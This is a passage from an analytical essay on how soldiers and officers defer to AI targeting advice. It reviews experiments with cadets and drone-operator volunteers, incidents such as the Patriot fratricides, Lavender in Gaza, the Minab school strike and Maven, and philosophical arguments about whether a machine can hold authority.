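Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more likely to change their answers on its advice. The estimated chance of doing so was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they understand. But the advice was right as often as it was wrong, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The share of changes that corrected an error is more informative. Among people who did badly in practice, it rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

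In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check every feature against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. (The paper also reports rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which divide the errors by all the AI trials, including those in which the advice was right.)

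The cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent during practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this, so skill at spotting aircraft is probably not the whole explanation. But AI background did not predict who made fewer errors, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI were responsible. The civilians had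 also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

According to the same paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure may overstate how little people trust AI, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and some of them may already have been right.

The cadets' result is mildly encouraging for soldiers in combat, because it shows that future commanders can resist a machine when they have the evidence in front of them and know how to read it. But it leaves open what they would do after ten hours on shift with a system that had been right all week.

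### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred much more when they had no evidence left to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which volunteers played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, the volunteers saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

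The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with the volunteer half the time, whatever the right answer was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
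| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after hearing the robot disagree. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed 68 percent of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They changed their answers more often when they were unsure of their first answer or thought the robot was intelligent.

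Deferring would have been sensible if the robot had been as accurate as the volunteers believed. When two people judge a yes-or-no question independently and disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. Suppose a volunteer is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 90 percent of the time. If enemies and civilians are equally likely, the volunteer should expect the robot to be right in about 78 percent of their disagreements. The volunteers' main mistake was therefore to believe the robot was so accurate. They had little basis for this belief, since the robot had said it was fallible and nobody had shown them its record.

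They would also have struggled to discover the mistake. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with such a volunteer about four times in 12 trials, while the random robot disagreed six times. Few people could tell those robots apart without being told who had been right. Military reviewers face a similar problem if nobody reports back on the strikes they approved.

Volunteers were less willing to overturn their own judgment that a place held civilians than their judgment that it held enemies. If officers share this reluctance, they will resist software more when it wrongly adds a target than when it wrongly confirms one. But they may still resist too little, and Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". An officer can usually look at an image for longer than the two-thirds of a second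 that volunteers had. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who get only a brief look, or who must judge a target from a summary because they no longer have the images.

### Advice about right and wrong

Many of the most important decisions in war have no answer that an experimenter can score, unlike whether an aircraft is an enemy's. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied one such decision among 62 U.S. military cadets. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one in a realistic simulation of a command center. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

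After the cadets had chosen, their assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the others had become more protective of civilians.

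The robot was as persuasive as the human, but it is less clear that the cadets were obeying either of them. At most 8 percent of their written explanations described simply following the assistant. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the lower death toll or the soldier's duty to bear the risks of war. Some accepted the robot's argument without accepting its authority. One of them wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and a cadet advised by a human wrote, "He's an idiot." People can misreport why they changed their minds. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers asked them to think again.

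The study had so few cadets that it could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human. One cadet could not remember who the human assistant was, which suggests that three months together had not always created much of a bond. Still, the result counts against the idea that people will automatically dismiss moral advice from a machine. Tossell and colleagues also cite earlier laboratory work in which robots in positions of authority obtained about as much obedience as humans did. Those encounters were brief. A robot in a laboratory gets some of its authority from the researchers who put it there, and military software would get much more from the army that issued it.

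In a Belgian experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the danger to others. The AI's behavior affected their moral decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. Yet an indirect measure suggested that they felt more in control when the moral choice was difficult.

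### The feeling of agency

The feeling of agency is a person's sense of being the author of an action and its consequences. Researchers could ask people about it, but those who have done harm have a motive to understate it. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* notes that someone might say "I was only following orders" to avoid blame. Many experiments therefore measure the feeling indirectly, through time perception. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than when the press is involuntary. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

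Emilie Caspar and her collaborators have used this method to study obedience. Volunteers work in pairs, and one can give the other a real, painful electric shock in return for a little money. In some rounds that volunteer freely chooses between a shock key and a no-shock key, and in others the experimenter orders which one to press. A tone follows every press, and the volunteer estimates the delay. In one early experiment, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 after an order. The longer estimate suggests that pressing the key felt a little less like the volunteers' own act when they were following orders.

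In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a commander to the experiment and found that the commander also felt less agency. The feeling does not seem to pass from the person who follows an order to the person who gives it. If the same happens in a headquarters, everybody involved in a shared decision could feel that it was somebody else's.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, then compared Belgian civilians with three military groups: junior cadets who had just begun their training, senior cadets who had completed about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant, and privates who had served for a similar time. Alongside the time estimates, the researchers measured the brain's electrical response to the tone, as a sign of how fully people processed the results of their actions.

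| Group | Feeling of agency stronger when free than under orders? | Brain response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Yes | Weaker under orders |
| Junior cadets | No | Weaker under orders |
| Senior cadets | Yes | Strong in both cases |
| Privates | No | Weak in both cases |

The junior cadets and privates had a weak sense of agency even when they were free to choose, much as they did under orders. Officer training appeared to reverse this. That suggests training people to answer for their decisions can strengthen their sense of making them, which would be good news for armies that want officers to stay in command of their machines.

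The researchers tested each group only once, however, so they did not observe anyone change. Perhaps only cadets with a strong feeling of agency stay long enough to become officers, but the researchers found that the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker feeling of agency than those who left. Education can also affect the brain response, and the senior cadets had master's degrees, while the privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The second study had only about 30 people in each military group.

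The orders in that experiment all came from people, and it made no difference whether a uniformed army captain or a civilian scientist gave them, so perhaps the source of an instruction matters less than the lack of a choice. Other studies tested machines directly. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) reports that people's time estimates grew progressively longer as a machine took over more of a task. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, found that people felt less agency when they thought a robot had intentions of its own. An officer who thinks of the targeting software as a colleague might therefore feel less agency over a strike than one who thinks of it as a map.

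Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people press a button jointly with another person or with a computer. In the human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed a stronger time effect, but this relationship did not appear when the partner was a computer. The method may therefore work less well for the human-machine teams that armed forces want to study. This might also help explain why one measure rose and the other fell in the Belgian drone experiment, though the two may track different things.

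### Why the feeling is not moral agency

Even a perfect measure of this feeling would not measure moral agency, because a person can have either one without the other. Someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may feel in control when the light changes. A soldier who has fired a gun ten thousand times may hardly feel that they are causing the next shot, yet could still decline to take it.

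Disobedience provides the clearest example. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, compared civilians with officer cadets who disobeyed orders. Refusing an order to prevent harm is about as plain an exercise of moral agency as an experiment can produce, but the cadets felt less agency than the civilians even when they disobeyed to help someone.

Two volunteers in Caspar's 2020 study withdrew when their turn came to give the shocks. Whatever their reasons, they were still able to stop despite the orders and the laboratory setting. Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a stronger feeling of agency helps people refuse a wrongful order, because hardly anyone disobeyed. They warn that people who don't feel in control of their actions may become morally disengaged. Bode's claim that routine work with AI can wear away moral agency depends on this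 link, which is plausible, but a longer time estimate does not establish it.

### Staffs and surveys

Most of these volunteers decided alone, whereas an officer works with a staff who might catch the machine's mistakes or repeat them. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the U.S. Army War College on July 18, 2025. A team of students on a course for headquarters staff used Donovan, a planning tool built on the language model GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it for 30 minutes before noticing the flaw. Even then, one player defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

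They describe this as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they hear. A hasty plan from a respected colonel might have anchored the team just as firmly, and the article does not describe a comparison that would test this. The team did eventually find the error. The episode offers a plausible picture of how deference works in a group, where a staff can lose half an hour before anyone has consciously decided to trust the software.

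In another exercise that month, Army strategists wrote American policy for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But they left out Taiwan, and the AI's output never mentioned it. One exercise with one older model is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such models cannot reason about the unfamiliar. The exercise is a better example of an error of omission. The strategists saw a confidently worded draft with no obvious mistakes, and nothing in it prompted them to ask what was missing. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

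Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but they record what people say rather than what they do. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the young civilians about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. When asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The cadets also followed wrong advice less often, so as a group they seem to have acted on their caution. Within the study, however, a person's stated attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

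Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College has surveyed officers and cadets about trust in military AI. He discussed the findings with Sparrow and Henschke in the podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Sparrow argued that people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be. Lushenko agreed, and said cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare. He also said senior officers had learned to support capabilities they did not trust, because military leaders commonly describe AI as game-changing. If so, distrust alone won't stop officers from using AI or approving what it recommends. Henschke added that whether people trust a system is separate from whether it deserves their trust.

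### When the team does worse than the machine

Too little deference can also be a problem. Ryseff (2024), an analyst at RAND, warns in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that people often work with AI so badly that the team performs worse than the AI would alone. Ryseff thinks this could force the Pentagon to choose between giving up human oversight and giving up an advantage to a less scrupulous enemy.

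According to Ryseff, experiments have repeatedly found that people defer more to an AI when it explains its answers, but the team doesn't become more accurate. Explanations are supposed to help people tell when to overrule the AI, and he gives two reasons why they don't. The first is that people tend to assume others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI shows none of the usual signs. The second is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, which is little help to someone who doesn't know how to reach the right one, and someone who does know could have judged the answer without it. This last point goes too far, because an explanation might remind an expert of a fact they had missed. But it fits the experiments with aircraft and drones, where people needed independent evidence more than a better argument from the adviser.

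Ryseff would rather build AI that is good at what people are bad at. His example is a program that looks for roadside bombs. Suppose soldiers can find 70 bombs out of 100. One program finds 80, but the soldiers would have found 65 of those anyway, so the team finds 85. Another program finds only 25, but the soldiers would have missed all of them, so the team finds 95. An army that tested each program by itself would buy the first, which helps less. The second would also leave the soldiers with a job that was clearly theirs, though these totals hold only if soldiers search as carefully with help as without it.

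### Too much, too little or about right

Judging whether people defer too much requires comparing how often they accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice, because their overall acceptance rate does not separate the two. People favored good advice over bad most when they had their own evidence and some idea of how well the adviser performed. The cadets who had an aircraft in front of them and a guide beside it had both. Holbrook's volunteers, who deferred far too much, had only a fading memory to check against the advice of a robot whose track record they did not know.

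People can defer too little when they are confident for poor reasons, or when they insist on correcting a machine that is better than they are. The experiments provide less evidence of this in military settings, partly because researchers have mostly looked for cases where people defer too much. An officer might also have a good reason to reject a technically correct recommendation, so a low acceptance rate could reflect judgment about proportion or timing, which a test of accuracy would not measure.

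These experiments may not have tested the most worrying conditions for real headquarters. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy targeting software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Good software can therefore make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes, even while it reduces the total number of mistakes.

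An AI may also influence people's judgment after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments on a classification task in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error without it. They did not improve over the unassisted trials, which suggests that they had adopted the AI's standard as their own. An officer who turned off the software to check its recommendations independently might therefore be relying on judgment that the software had helped to form.

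A more realistic test of military deference would have experienced officers work whole shifts with a system that was right perhaps 98 percent of the time. They would have real images to examine and a commander who wanted results, and the test would count the targets they missed as well as the wrong ones they approved. None of these experiments comes close to that, and the cadets who resisted bad advice so well made only ten decisions each.

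## What real operations show about human approval

Real operations involve tired crews, trusted systems and deadly consequences, all of which the experiments lacked. But there is no comparison group, and the force that made a mistake usually controls the evidence about it. For each operation, it helps to ask whether a human decided, whether that person could have judged otherwise, and whether a team without AI would have avoided the error.

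### The Patriot crews in 2003

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software classified objects by how they flew, using fixed rules rather than AI in the modern sense. The Tornado's flight path fitted the rules for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry's 2004 findings.

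The crew could check the label by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the codes for another type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace either. The board also found that the missile rules were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that training had not taught crews to recognize false alarms.

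In early April, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's later account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the battery was set to fire automatically and did so. A human was in the loop in that the missile could not have launched without the officer's order, but the officer had not decided to fire.

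A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, they faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software detected all nine missiles but misclassified just one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, about 41 of its 50 alarms would be false. Commanders could have worked out beforehand that nearly everything in the sky would be friendly, and told crews to treat a lone missile warning with suspicion.

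The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire and had the authority not to. But they had little evidence against the software's label, and they thought waiting might kill them. Without the automation, a crew might have spared the Tornado, but it would also have had little chance of stopping the ballistic missiles. Removing the automation was therefore a poor remedy, and the task force instead recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training.

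### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide whether to fire because they thought a missile was approaching. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly took less time than that to decide whether to approve strikes on people who posed no immediate threat to them.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a program that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that, early in the war, the army let them adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One described spending about 20 seconds on a target, and the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups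 had no women.

The army had reportedly checked several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking only that each person was male would catch the women among them and almost nobody else. Five officers spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 41 hours.

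The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The accounts conflict more about what the program did than about the reviews, because an army can require an independent examination on paper while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Records of how long reviews lasted and how many targets officers rejected would help show how thorough the reviews were.

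If the six officers are right, people made decisions at two levels. Junior officers approved names with little basis for rejecting any of them. Their superiors had chosen how much checking to require, and could have chosen differently because they knew the error rate and had more than a few seconds to decide.

A team without Lavender would probably have struggled to list so many people. But people, not software, decided how many bystanders the army would accept killing. The same officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, which the army disputes. Under that rule, even a perfectly accurate list compiled by hand would have led to many civilian deaths.

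### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, is the most recent case and has the most public evidence about the victims. Early counts of 168 or more dead were too high. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor lowered the Iranian count to 156 in April. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council puts the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

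The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. U.S. intelligence on the site was out of date, possibly in part because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

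The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door (summarized in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and accused the United States of recklessness, according to passages quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. The mission's finding that the United States deliberately targeted the building does not mean that anyone knew it was full of children. Its report cites civil society groups that thought failed verification and outdated intelligence were the most likely explanation.

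The White House and State Department rejected the report. As of June, the U.S. government had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Pentagon has its own inquiry but had not released the findings by mid-September. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded them in July. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that the inquiry had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard intelligence review. Most of what the public knows about how the U.S. chose the target therefore comes from anonymous sources whose motives it cannot check.

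### Warnings about old data

Later reports make it harder to accept the suggestion in Semafor's March account that the people who reviewed the target had little reason to doubt it.

Three unnamed sources told CNN that before the strike on a school in Minab, senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts about the old intelligence, and the sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators also found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note and the military's systems did not share information properly.

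Both accounts could be true. An alert that an entry is old gives an officer a reason to look again, and the analyst's note could have shown where to look. An officer might have seen the alert but not the note.

If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed a reason for doubt before the Minab strike and people went ahead anyway, so this was not simply a case of people believing a machine too readily. Alerts can also lose their effect if they are too common. If most entries for Iran carried the same alert, an officer would have learned little from it about any particular building.

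The military had ways to check. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site, and that specialists can compare old and new satellite images for changes. It was unclear whether anyone had asked them to. The military also had more time than the Patriot crews, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. If an analyst needed an hour to re-check each of the first day's 1,000 targets, six analysts working around the clock could have finished in a week, a small effort for a military that can strike that many targets in a day.

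A person who saw only coordinates and an outdated label may have had no real chance to judge otherwise, while the leaders who set the pace of the work did. It is not publicly known who approved the strike or what was on their screen. Once the strike was under way, there was also little chance to correct the mistake. A teacher who survived told reporters that a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. The airman over Kosovo had a live picture and could steer his missile aside, but nobody could have assessed the first explosion in Minab in time to stop the second.

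### What Maven may have contributed

The Pentagon has not said publicly whether Maven recommended the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that U.S. Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI had played a role, citing the pending investigation. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, according to officials cited by The New York Times.

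Press accounts also disagree about how Maven chooses targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters for Minab because, if people had wrongly recorded the school as a military building years earlier, Maven could have placed that record high on a list without any AI model misidentifying anything. Maven would then have passed on a human mistake and made the target look more urgent.

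Maven's known error rates don't settle this. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its rate fell below 30 percent. AI has improved since then, and these figures measure how well Maven identifies objects, which is a different task. The missiles hit the building that somebody had chosen, and the mistake was about what that building was for.

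People have made the same kind of mistake without modern AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. A slower, all-human team might therefore have attacked the school in Minab too.

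A team without Maven might have attacked on a different day, which could have saved most of the victims. According to Airwars, parents told reporters that they had half an hour or less between the first notice that the school was closing and the strike. Many children were still waiting to be picked up. If such a team had managed only a tenth as many targets on the first day, it might have left a minor naval site until later, when the classrooms would probably have been empty. This is speculative, since planners might have put the base near the top of even a short list. But it shows how speed can lead to deaths even when the software has not misidentified anything.

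Decisions unrelated to AI may have mattered more. In 2022, the Pentagon launched a program to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analyzing the risks more closely before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. They were speaking about military operations in general, but the planners of the Minab strike lacked such a map of civilians.

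The proposed fix for the gaps in the targeting system is more AI, according to The Decoder. This makes some sense, because software is well suited to comparing thousands of satellite images and finding a forgotten note in another database. But if people ignored the existing alerts, better ones will help only if somebody has to respond to them before a strike can go ahead.

Minab was still under investigation when Congress held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that critics said targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Approving a target takes a moment, however old the information is. Authenticating it means finding out whether the information is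 still true, so an army can speed up approvals without speeding up authentication.

### Maven's early years in Somalia and Syria

We cannot tell from a single strike whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, looked for a pattern in Somalia. Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase there used by American special forces, after developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

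This comparison over time cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The military still keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which strikes did. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

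Total civilian deaths can rise even when the average strike kills fewer civilians. Suppose that 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before the software arrived, and 60 strikes killed 24 afterward. Deaths more than doubled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Whether the software did any good would depend on whether it also made the additional 40 strikes possible. If it did, it could have increased total civilian deaths while reducing deaths per strike.

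Still, the study doesn't provide the evidence of reduced harm needed to claim that AI has already made American strikes safer. The Pentagon could provide better evidence by comparing strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders saved the software for the hardest targets.

Maven's contribution is easier to see in another strike Shabibi describes. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. One of the men inside, a farm laborer named Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work.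 The friends died, and he lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

In Barisha too, a human made the decision. The commander could have held fire or asked for a closer look, though it is unclear how much time there was. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which would probably have driven on unnoticed without Maven. But if Barakat's account is right, the detection gave the commander one more thing to judge during a raid, and the commander misjudged it.

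## Is obeying a machine different from obeying an officer?

Soldiers have always risked their lives and killed on other people's orders. A private who attacks a hill on a captain's orders may know less about the reasons than an officer who works through an AI-ranked list of targets. If following orders is compatible with moral agency, critics of military AI need to explain what changes when the instruction comes from software.

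Sparrow and Henschke expect AI-led teams to win battles, but they take several moral objections seriously. One is that a machine would not care about its troops and might use them as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. They treat the specific worry that it would waste lives as a doubt about its competence, which a record of lower casualties should eventually answer. The other objections would apply even if the machine wasted no lives.

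### Being used and being dominated

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. A commander who sends a platoon to hold a bridge is using the platoon, but can still respect its members as people with free will. It is hard to see how software could show that respect, so soldiers directed by software might become mere tools.

Another objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they can act as they wish only because someone powerful allows it. On this view, laws are compatible with freedom when they come from deliberation that tracks citizens' interests. Sparrow and Henschke are tempted to say that a machine's power is always arbitrary, because a machine cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that deliberation requires.

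They think both objections have merit but struggle to state either one in a way that does not also apply to human officers. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist. They are arguably subject to their superiors' arbitrary power too, and military necessity may force a commander to act against the soldiers' interests.

That reply relies heavily on consent, which conscripts never gave. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to someone carried onto a ship without their consent, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. But a conscript can make the same complaint about a human officer.

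The Kantian objection also applies only if the soldiers serve somebody's purposes. Software that sends a platoon to a bridge is pursuing goals that people gave it, and those people are using the platoon. They may do so with or without respect for the soldiers, just as officers at a distant headquarters may move units around a map without thinking about anyone in them.

The republican objection does point to a difference, though an avoidable one. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, examines AI as a way of exercising power over people and asks who has the authority to exercise it. Military law limits a captain's power over a private by forbidding some orders, and a court can punish the captain for giving them. Soldiers would be worse off than they were under the captain if a contractor had set how much danger the software will accept for infantry, and they could neither learn the setting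 nor complain about it. An army could fix this by making a named officer choose the setting and answer complaints about it.

### What machine command would express

Sparrow and Henschke still sense that something would be wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths. Humans are valuable in a way that machines are not, and putting humans under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines are more important, or at least better.

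Following a machine does not always imply that it ranks above the people who follow it. Drivers stop at traffic lights without feeling that the lights outrank them, and software can be better than people at a task without being more important. The objection is most convincing when an army must choose between protecting a machine and protecting a soldier. If an army risks three infantrymen to recover a damaged robot because the robot is expensive, it has ranked the robot above them, and it would have done so even if a human gave the order. The message an army sends may therefore depend more on how it weighs lives against equipment than on whether a human or a machine gives the order.

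Sparrow and Henschke add that the objection may also apply to autonomous weapons. They find it difficult to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do. An army that rejected AI squad leaders for this reason but bought autonomous weapons would need to justify treating the two differently.

### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to decide when anyone should obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) describes the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nothing could justify it, because each of us has a duty to always act on our own moral assessment. Raz replied that we sometimes act worse when we insist on judging for ourselves.

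The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes three parts of Raz's account of authority. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. It normally has authority over a person if that person is likely to act better on those reasons by following its directives than by weighing the reasons directly. Its directives then replace the person's own weighing rather than adding another reason to weigh.

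A reliable targeting system can seem to pass this test. An officer already has strong reasons to hit rocket launchers and spare harmless trucks, and will act on those reasons better by following a program that tells the two apart more accurately than the officer can. If the officer weighs the same images again, the result could be worse, as it was for the hypothetical analyst who identified fewer vehicles with the software than the software did alone. In Raz's view, the program's answer replaces the officer's own weighing of the images, because the program has already taken them into account.

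The program's answer cannot, however, replace a phone call reporting that refugees are asleep in one of the trucks, because the program never had that information. Raz also thought that people could depart from a rule in clear cases without reconsidering every decision. But a school that an old database lists as a barracks will not look like a clear case to an officer who sees only the database entry.

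Under Raz's test, a program can have authority over some people and on some questions but not others. It might have authority over a tired lieutenant but not over an analyst who has watched the road for a month, and on what a vehicle is but not on whether to destroy it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's ideas to AI and separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. Identifying launchers well gives a program only theoretical authority. Whether to bomb a launcher parked beside a clinic depends on how much harm to the patients the attack could justify, and the program's accuracy in identifying vehicles is no evidence that it can judge this.

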